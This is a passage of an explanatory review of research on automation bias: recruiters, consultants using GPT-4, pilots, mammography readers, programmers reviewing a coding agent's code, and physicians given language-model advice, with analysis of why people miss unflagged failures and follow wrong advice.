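The 70% figure is an average over particular tasks and people, though it is sometimes treated as a minimum standard for an AI system. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time alone has little reason to defer to an AI that is right 80% of the time, while someone who would otherwise be guessing may gain from one that is right 65% of the time.

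### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less as a system improves, a better system could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out this argument in a formal model and tests it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate after seeing an AI's score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have the probability density as^(a−1), and other candidates' scores have the density a(1−s)^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1, the score carries no information, and as a grows, the score comes closer to showing for certain whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can follow the score or check, at a cost C, and learn the right answer for certain. A right decision is worth 1, so checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C. This is the cost-of-checking rule with c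 and L both set to 1.

Suppose that half the candidates are good and that C is 0.1. With a = 2, the AI alone would be right 75% of the time. The recruiter follows it without checking when the score is below 0.1 or above 0.9, which is 20% of cases, and 1% of final decisions are wrong. With a = 3, the AI alone would be right 87.5% of the time. The recruiter now follows it without checking in 59% of cases, so more final decisions are wrong (1.6%) even though the AI is better.

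But the recruiter has not made an error of judgement. Over 1,000 candidates, the better AI leads to between five and six more wrong decisions but saves 394 checks, which the recruiter values at about 39 right decisions. The extra mistakes are a problem only if the recruiter and the employer weigh the effort of checking against mistakes differently. A recruiter who does the checking but bears little of the loss from a bad hire will check less than the employer would want. The remedy is to change the recruiter's incentives or make checking easier, rather than to make the AI worse.

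Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or every time. The instructions included the AI's accuracy, given as "more than 99%" for the last group. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice, but not on the other 32.

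Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 seconds for those with the 85% AI and 20 seconds for those with none. They also followed the AI's recommendations less often. Recruiters with the better AI worked about as long as those with no AI, so it would be more accurate to say that the worse AI made people look longer than to say, as the paper's title suggests, that the better AI put them to sleep.

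The extra time did little to improve recruiters' decisions. They were right 75.4% of the time with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the worse AI had a clearer lead on a second measure, which gave more credit for right answers held with confidence, but this lead was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew the opposite lesson from these results. Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed it, so using their own judgement lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, whereas Dell'Acqua's model assumes that checking a case always gives the right answer. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also noted that the two groups'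 instructions differed in several words besides the accuracy figure, such as whether the AI had performed "well" or "very well", so it isn't clear which difference the recruiters responded to. He thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to reproduce the difference in time and effort than the difference in accuracy.

The recruiters could not have learned much from practice either. They judged only eight practice applications with the AI, and in that many the better system would make an average of 1.2 mistakes and the worse system 2.

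The group with the perfect AI shows most clearly that people misjudge when to intervene. These recruiters had read that the AI was almost never wrong, and had seen it make no mistakes in practice. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was an error. Recruiters who described themselves as experienced were slightly less accurate with this AI than other recruiters (about 84% compared with 87%), although they accounted for most of the gain from the AI that was 75% accurate. They seem to have relied more on their own judgement whether or not it was needed.

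### Consultants and a task outside the AI's ability

The recruiters knew how reliable their AI was overall. People who use a general-purpose language model face a harder problem, because its reliability can change from one task to the next. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied this in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and GPT-4. They call the limit of an AI's abilities a "jagged" frontier because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it.

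About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, from finding ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 30% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if given only the instructions and the material. The right recommendation came from 84.5% of consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing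 prompts. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failure to over-reliance rather than ignorance of the task. The results of the consultants without AI support this, since random assignment makes it unlikely that they were more able. Those consultants spent nearly 38 minutes on the case, while consultants with GPT-4 spent about 7 minutes less without the introduction and 11 minutes less with it.

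These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that the time saved in both AI groups was worth the loss of accuracy only if a wrong recommendation did less harm than losing about 50 minutes of a consultant's time. That is very unlikely for advice to a chief executive about which brand to invest in. But the estimate depends on knowing that GPT-4 would fail on this task. On the shoe tasks, the consultants had good reason to rely on GPT-4.

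The quality of the writing did not show which recommendations were wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations for coherence on a ten-point scale, and the average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the introduction. Even among consultants who got the answer wrong, those with GPT-4 wrote more coherent recommendations. A manager who checked only the less coherent recommendations would therefore tend to miss errors made with the AI's help.

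The experiment shows how much damage a failure can do on a task that looks routine, but not how often such failures happen, because the researchers deliberately built a case that the model would get wrong. It also did not directly test whether people can tell the two kinds of task apart, because each consultant worked on only one kind and never had to decide which of several tasks deserved a closer look.

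GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may well solve the brand case without help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any given task beyond one model's abilities may be within a newer model's. Reviewers who have learned where one model fails may then waste checks on cases that its successor handles well, and miss the successor's new mistakes. An organisation that sorts cases by past error rates has the same problem, and needs to re-estimate those rates whenever the model changes.

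## Noticing failures that the system does not flag

An organisation can sort cases by risk only if it knows which features are associated with error, and some failures have no such features. For example, a monitoring system may overlook a fault, or a program may pass its tests with a mistake still in it. The reviewer sees no warning in either case, and often makes an omission error by failing to notice the problem, even when the information that would reveal it is on the screen.

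### How attention leaves an automated task

The best-known evidence comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation, 40 participants tracked a moving target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and respond to any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

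People whose automation had constant reliability detected only 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people with either kind of automation detected nearly all of the missed malfunctions. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, but people overlooked them when they had other work and no reason to keep checking the automation. Since the constant group included people with poor automation as well as good, consistent reliability may contribute to overlooked malfunctions as much as high reliability does.

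An earlier experiment, reported in Thackray and Touchstone (1989), *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*, found no clear evidence that a computer aid made people worse at detecting conflicts. Participants watched a simulated radar display for aircraft on conflicting courses, with or without an aid that warned of conflicts. The aid failed once early in a two-hour session and once late. People with the aid were slower to respond to the first failure, but not to the second. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the experiment found little effect because participants had nothing else to do, so they added the tracking and fuel tasks to their own experiment.

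In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey used this contrast to explain complacency more generally. They argued that it arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. The person has to respond to the manual tasks every few seconds, or they visibly go wrong. The automated task needs no response, and each period without trouble makes it easier to leave alone, so attention drifts towards the manual work. This can happen without laziness or even much trust in the machine. Wickens and Dixon argued that operators may know an aid is imperfect and still depend on it because they need their attention for other things. Such dependence does not by itself show that they check the aid too rarely.

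Eye-movement data fit this explanation. In one experiment described in the 2010 review, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid, and those who missed it had looked less at the radar display. Pilots in simulated flight also missed more engine faults when an automated system monitored the engine than when they monitored it themselves.

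Designers cannot fully solve the problem by putting the automated task in direct view, because where people look is only part of it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 with 12 people by moving the gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre. People with constant automation still monitored poorly, while those with variable automation did not. The experiment was small, but it agrees with the everyday experience of looking straight at something without taking it in. So an employer who uses eye-tracking to confirm that staff are looking at a display still doesn't know whether they are checking it.

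### A single failure

People in these experiments usually met many failures, unlike people in most jobs. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave each person just one in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. One group did three flight tasks at once, another did only the flight monitoring task, and a third did a simple visual watching task. Among people doing all three flight tasks or the simple watching task, more detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. People who did only the flight monitoring detected it equally well in both periods.

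The decline on the simple watching task complicates the attention account, because these people had no other task to distract them. Psychologists have long known that people get worse over time at watching for rare events, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a recent review of studies in the military, healthcare, nuclear plants, air traffic control and lifeguarding, which found that performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes of starting. They describe passive monitoring of an automated system as perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention, and argue that more reliable AI will make monitoring even harder.

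Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory declines do not always carry over to real workplaces, and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate by using their knowledge of the situation. They also say that whether attention has a hard biological limit remains an open question. The flight-monitoring results show that the decline is not universal, since a person with an informative display to watch and no other task can stay effective for half an hour.

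### The same events with an aid and without one

In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people miss more of the same events with an aid than without one. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges went into a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and said what to do.

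The eight flights included 100 events, and the aid did not flag six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Even a wrong response counted as noticing the event, so the difference does not reflect mistakes about which button to press.

The students were told in the instructions that the aid could miss events and that the gauges and map were always accurate. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A general belief that a system makes mistakes therefore does little to help people notice when it fails to flag something. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events, with a correlation of about 0.44. Handing over responsibility may have led to the misses, but the students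 answered the questions afterwards and could have been describing what they had noticed about their own behaviour.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aided students got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct, about two fewer where it failed to flag the event, and nearly four fewer where it gave a false instruction. On these figures, an employer should prefer the aid unless the errors it causes are, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the errors it prevents. That might well be the case in a cockpit if the events an aid fails to flag are also the unusual and dangerous ones.

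Adding a second person did not significantly reduce the number of missed events in a second experiment by Skitka, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs made up of a pilot and a co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. Participants missed an average of 1.85 events out of six. Explaining omission errors to people beforehand did not help either, although it did reduce the number of false instructions they followed. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the experiment did not test the effect of a dedicated watcher. However, most organisations would probably also give a second person other work to do.

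### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In the flight experiments, anyone who looked at a gauge could see whether it was in the red, but in medicine the reviewer may look at the right place and still be unsure. Breast-screening software, for example, marks possible signs of cancer on X-ray images. A specialist examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The marks are meant only to draw attention to features that the specialist might overlook, so the specialist should examine an unmarked image just as they would without the software.

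Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 practising readers 60 cases, 30 of which were cancers. They deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed, either by placing no marks or by marking only the wrong areas. The readers recalled 52% of the cancers, far fewer than the researchers expected. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the team gave them to 19 other readers without the software. These readers detected 46% of the cancers the software had left unmarked, compared with 21% for the readers who had the software.

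The researchers planned the comparison only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Most of the others in both groups were radiographers and breast clinicians, whom the original trial classed as less qualified. If qualifications mattered, they should have favoured the group with the software, which did worse. The cases were also hard enough that even readers without the software missed more than half of the unmarked cancers.

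The readers had no joystick to distract them, so competition between tasks cannot be the main explanation here. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) offers several others. A reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly. A reader may also find a suspicious feature but decide it is probably harmless because the software has not marked it. In the second case, the reader looks carefully but still makes the wrong decision, because they need to be more suspicious to recall a patient when there is no mark.

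Neither reader is necessarily complacent. Screening services cannot recall everyone, so a reader who recalls more women because of the software's marks has a reason to require stronger evidence before recalling women whose images have no marks. Many false marks can also tire readers or leave them short of time. Alberdi and colleagues found the harmful effects even though readers reported mistrusting the software, which suggests that telling readers to trust it less would not remove those effects.

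### How much silence should mean

Treating an unmarked image as good news is partly rational. Earlier tests put the software's detection rate at around 90%, so if 60 of 10,000 women had cancer, it would mark about 54 of the cancers and leave six unmarked. In the 2004 study's cases, it left 27% of healthy women's images unmarked, or about 2,684 here. An unmarked image would then have about a 1 in 450 chance of showing cancer, compared with 1 in 135 for a marked image and 1 in 167 overall. The absence of a mark changes the odds more than a mark does because the software also marks most healthy women's images.

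A reader who has learned this from experience is right, but applying it becomes harmful when an image already looks suspicious or when the software starts missing more cancers than it used to. In the 2004 test, the researchers created the second situation on purpose. The readers had recently taken part in a trial in which the software missed at most about a third of the cancers, and the researchers tried to hide that it now missed two-thirds.

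Studies before 2004 had concluded that the software either helped on average or made no difference, but an average can hide losses on unmarked cancers. If detection of the six unmarked cancers in this example falls from 46% to 21%, readers miss one or two more cancers. An improvement of about three percentage points on the other 54 would offset that loss in the average, but the gains and losses fall on different women. If the software's misses are concentrated in one age group or one type of tumour, a clinic may improve its average while making screening worse for those patients.

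### Code that passes its checks

When a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs with little supervision, reports that it has finished and the automatic tests pass, nothing prompts the reviewer to read further. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said they did not go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

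Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who knew Python. Each used an agent for six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code for two of them. For another two, its code had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. For the remaining two, its code had a silent defect and passed the checks. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

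Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They readily noticed the visible failures, which they could hardly have missed because they had to get the checks to pass before moving on. In 79% of the silent cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not use their confidence to decide which work to check again.

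In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up customers' charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five more, they produced such evidence but misread it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

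This failure differs from the one in the flight simulator. The participants had only one task at a time and often tested the code, but they didn't know what to test. Skill therefore made a difference: beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Catch rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

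Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others find it. Recordings of eye movements and heart activity did not reliably distinguish participants who caught a defect from those who missed it. Successful participants spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so frequent typing is a poor sign of careful review.

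The study also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues take this as a hint that renewed attention fades quickly, but stress that the second group had only six people. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed 39%. If the extra care had worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%, so chance or harder tasks may account for much of the drop.

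Participants improved more clearly after feedback. After three tasks, they saw which of their solutions had been right, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but recognised more defects. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them think there "might be a trap in the questions". People who know they are being tested can draw that conclusion, but a programmer at work, whose silent defects may not come to light for months, usually gets no such hint.

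### From laboratory failures to rare ones

In all of these studies, the reviewer had some way to discover the failure, but the system gave no sign that the reviewer needed to use it. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, which people at work seldom do. However, to collect enough data, the researchers made failures far more common than they would be in any system people would use.

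The aid in Skitka's study failed to announce an event about once every 11 minutes. The coding agent produced a silent defect in one task out of three, and the screening software missed two-thirds of the cancers in the 2004 test, compared with around a tenth in earlier evaluations. Laboratory participants met failures often enough to learn from them, and many knew beforehand that some would occur. On the Royal Majesty, by contrast, the equipment had worked well for years.

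People at work would therefore probably miss an even larger share of unflagged failures, other things being equal. The single-failure experiment supports this, since people did worse when the failure came after 20 minutes of faultless operation than when it came early. But a pilot has far more training than a student participant and far more to lose from a mistake. One participant in the coding study said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Real failures may also last longer or leave more traces. The gauges in Skitka's experiment returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas the position shown on the Royal Majesty was wrong for more than 33 hours.

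For these reasons, none of the percentages can be carried over to a workplace. An organisation cannot assume, for example, that its staff will catch 39% of silent defects just because programmers in a study did. The comparisons within each study are more dependable. People detected the same events less often when an aid was supposed to announce them, and also when they had other work to do.

### Workload and the design of silence

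Employers usually automate a task so that staff can do something else, and then count on them to notice when the automation fails. The 1993 experiment suggests that staff cannot easily do both. A realistic plan would count monitoring time as work. If a nurse has to watch an automated monitor closely while also admitting patients, the automation has freed less of the nurse's time than the employer assumed when setting the rota.

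Making someone a full-time watcher may not help, because attention can fall quickly on a dull task. Sharpe and colleagues recommend limits on continuous monitoring and regular rotation, but note that there are no agreed standards for how long a spell should last. For failures that persist, short checks at fixed times may work better. The reviewer puts other work aside for a few minutes and compares the system's output with an independent source. This is based on the condition in which people detected nearly every failure, though the experiments did not test such a schedule. Such checks would have suited a ship drifting slowly off course, but they cannot help with faults that need a response within seconds. For those, the organisation needs a second, independent alarm or a way to make the fault harmless.

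Changing the workload will help less in the screening and coding cases, where people paid attention but were too reassured by what they saw. Those reviewers need to know why the system has flagged nothing. An empty screen can mean that the system examined the case and found nothing, that it could not examine the case, or that it has stopped working. The reviewer should be able to tell which without investigating. Passing tests are ambiguous in the same way. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding tools should make clear what the tests cover and highlight the requirements they leave out. They did not try this, but it addresses the most common failure in their study, in which people ran more checks without running the one that mattered.

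If designers make the system flag more cases, it will miss fewer, but reviewers will have more false alarms to deal with and more reason to ignore the cases it leaves unflagged. Requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks should encourage a full search. But Alberdi and colleagues warn that this could add to time pressure, and may fail if knowing the marks are coming has already made readers less cautious.

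An organisation can estimate how often its system misses cases that need human judgement by having people review a random sample of unflagged cases without knowing that the system did not flag them. Reviewers who know this may search less thoroughly, as the screening readers seem to have done, and the sample will then make the system look safer than it is.

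## Recognising advice that is wrong

People often follow wrong advice even when evidence against it is available, although wrong advice should be easier to catch than a failure to raise an alert because it gives the reviewer something specific to check. These commission errors happen in three ways. In *incomplete checking*, the reviewer never looks at the evidence that contradicts the advice. In *discounting*, the reviewer sees that evidence but gives it too little weight. In *looking without seeing*, the reviewer opens the right page but does not absorb its contents.

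The record shows only that the reviewer approved a wrong answer, not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Requiring staff to open every file before they approve a decision may reduce incomplete checking, but it will do little to stop them from discounting what they read or looking at it without taking it in.

### False alarms in the cockpit

Some of the earliest evidence comes from airline crews. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews in a flight simulator conflicting signs of engine trouble. An electronic checklist that read the aircraft's sensors recommended shutting down one engine, although the instruments showed that this engine was recovering and the other was more badly damaged. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. The 25% figure suggests that the situation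 was confusing even without wrong advice, so the electronic checklist accounts for only the difference between the two figures. Crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before they acted, which suggests that they did not check fully.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave professional pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire, with no other sign of a fire. Every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered at least one supporting sign that had not been there.

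A pilot could reasonably shut down an engine because of a fire warning that is probably false, since an airliner can fly with one engine off but an ignored fire may destroy it. The pilots' false memories of other signs of fire make it less likely that they reasoned this way, because a pilot who knowingly acted on a single doubtful message would not have needed further signs. The experiment cannot show whether these memories influenced the decision or whether the pilots filled in the gaps later. Either way, a reviewer who is asked why they accepted a piece of advice may give a sincere but wrong answer.

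### Telling the three routes apart

To find out which route led to an error, a researcher needs to know what each person looked at and what they concluded from it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a task, built by a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, that records both. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, a warning light came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. The student could accept it at once or check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses, so the clicks showed whether a student had looked at all the evidence needed.

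In the group's early experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. In one experiment, about 43% missed the first wrong diagnosis, and half of them had viewed all the data they needed to reject it.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), then examined why this happened. They trained 88 students for about four hours to diagnose faults by hand, and admitted only those who passed a test. They said the aid was reliable but not perfect, and told the students to check every diagnosis before confirming it. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the program stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student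 had looked at, and how those readings related to one another.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not looked at all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have little or no awareness of what the readings showed. The remaining student apparently understood the contrary evidence but followed the aid anyway.

Eleven errors are too few to establish how common each route is. Five in eleven is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 77%. A student who had noticed a reading might also have forgotten it by the time the researchers asked. Even so, a substantial share of errors across these experiments came from people who had gone through every step of the check, and an audit of which screens they had opened would have found nothing wrong.

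Students who had never seen the aid fail looked at 92% of the readings they needed while its diagnoses were correct. Such diligent checking may help to explain why people look at a reading without taking it in, because someone who has confirmed the same kind of diagnosis many times can keep up the routine after they have stopped thinking about the result.

### What one earlier failure changed

In the 2010 experiment, the aid also gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 students (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen the aid fail earlier. Students who had seen the early failure also looked at more of the necessary readings (97% on average) and did not take measurably longer.

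A longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference to whether students followed the wrong one. Six of the 22 students who had seen five correct diagnoses and no failures followed it, compared with three of the 22 who had seen twenty. But twenty diagnoses over two hours are a poor substitute for the years over which an officer or a doctor comes to trust a system. Reichenbach and colleagues did find that a single failure lowered students' trust far more than a correct diagnosis raised it, and that trust recovered slowly over the next ten or so correct diagnoses.

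The kind of failure people have experienced also matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report an experiment with 24 people on a similar task. Some participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later watched the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and made just as many commission errors. They seem to have learned that the alarms could fail but not that the diagnoses could be wrong. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on commission errors, but it doesn't support the idea that experiencing one kind of failure makes people careful about the whole system.

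Studies disagree on whether more detailed advice causes more errors. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended an action. They often followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. But when Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that did progressively more of the work, they found similar automation bias with all three. An organisation therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch more errors if its AI gives information without recommending an action.

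### When it is reasonable to discount the evidence

Someone who sees evidence against the advice and still follows it may be reasoning well. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that an error that looks like complacency may instead come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, as with the breast-screening readers.

Suppose that an AI is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. A warning sign, such as an odd laboratory result, appears in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. That is 40 of the 50 wrong cases and 95 of the 950 right ones, so when the reviewer sees the sign, the AI is still right about 70% of the time. A reviewer who had to choose at that point would do best to follow the AI, but would sometimes make a commission error by following wrong advice.

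Suppose that a second, independent sign is equally informative. Both signs will appear in 32 of the wrong cases and about 10 of the right ones, so the AI is wrong about 77% of the time when both are present. A reviewer who compares each sign with the AI's good record and dismisses it before considering the next will miss this. Together, the signs that the Royal Majesty was off course probably outweighed its position display, even if no single sign did. The ship's second officer may have dismissed them one at a time.

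The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but two laboratory results from the same contaminated sample would not be independent. It also allows only a choice between the AI's answer and the reviewer's. A reviewer can often investigate further, and a 30% chance of error usually justifies another check even when it doesn't justify overruling the AI. Discounting is most harmful when the reviewer treats a single sign as too weak to act on and therefore doesn't investigate.

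### Radiologists and wrong ratings

Students in a space-capsule simulation have only a few hours' experience, so experts might do better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious and guides what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

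| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The columns show the keep rates and catch rates discussed earlier. Experience made little difference to the keep rate but more than doubled the catch rate. Even the most experienced radiologists, however, gave a wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

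The falls in accuracy exaggerate the harm done by wrong advice, though they are often taken as a measure of it. The left-hand column shows how radiologists performed with correct advice, and they might have done worse alone. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and some of those with wrong suggestions may have been harder. To measure the harm, the researchers would have needed radiologists to rate the same images without suggestions.

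The suggestions also did not come from a real AI. Dratsch and colleagues chose which ones would be wrong, and a real system may make mistakes on different images, where a radiologist's own judgement might be better or worse. As in the experiments on unflagged failures, errors were far more common than they would be at work, occurring in 30% of the 40 test cases.

At these rates, the least experienced radiologists would have read about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly, and the most experienced about 71%. The system's suggestions were right 70% of the time. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same rates would give about 77% and 80%. The most experienced radiologists would still catch more of the system's errors, but most of their own mistakes would come from rejecting correct suggestions.

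*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which diagnostic accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify. Ease of verification may also explain the effect of experience, since an expert may find a rating easier to check than a beginner does, and so catch more errors without being any less trusting.

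### Wrong advice from language models

Language models can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis, and trials have begun to test how this affects physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using such models critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

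The average understates the effect on the three affected cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the shortfall on the affected cases was about 23 points. But as in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without advice, so part of the shortfall may come from losing good advice rather than from abandoning a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) avoided this problem in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients who were simulated by a language model and had conditions that were hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it also listened and produced diagnoses, but the physician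 did not see them, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistakes as the assistant without its influence.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 57% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 40% if it was hidden. The 57% figure alone would overstate over-reliance, because physicians often made the same error without seeing the suggestion, presumably because the same symptoms misled both them and the assistant. The difference was about 16 percentage points, or 17 after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37. The trial therefore suggests but does not establish that seeing the wrong suggestions led physicians into error.

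The published counts also show what happened when the assistant was right:

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Physician matched it when shown | Physician matched it when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |

Good and bad suggestions influenced physicians about equally. If physicians could tell them apart, the good ones would have had much more influence. The numbers are too small to rule out some ability to do so, but there is no sign of it in the results.

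The counts also give a rough estimate of the catch rate. Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 79 of the 140 consultations where the advice was visible and 61 of the 120 where it was hidden. If every right diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion in cases where the assistant was right, then physicians were right in 6 of the 51 cases where they saw wrong advice (12%) and 14 of the 47 where the wrong advice was hidden (30%).

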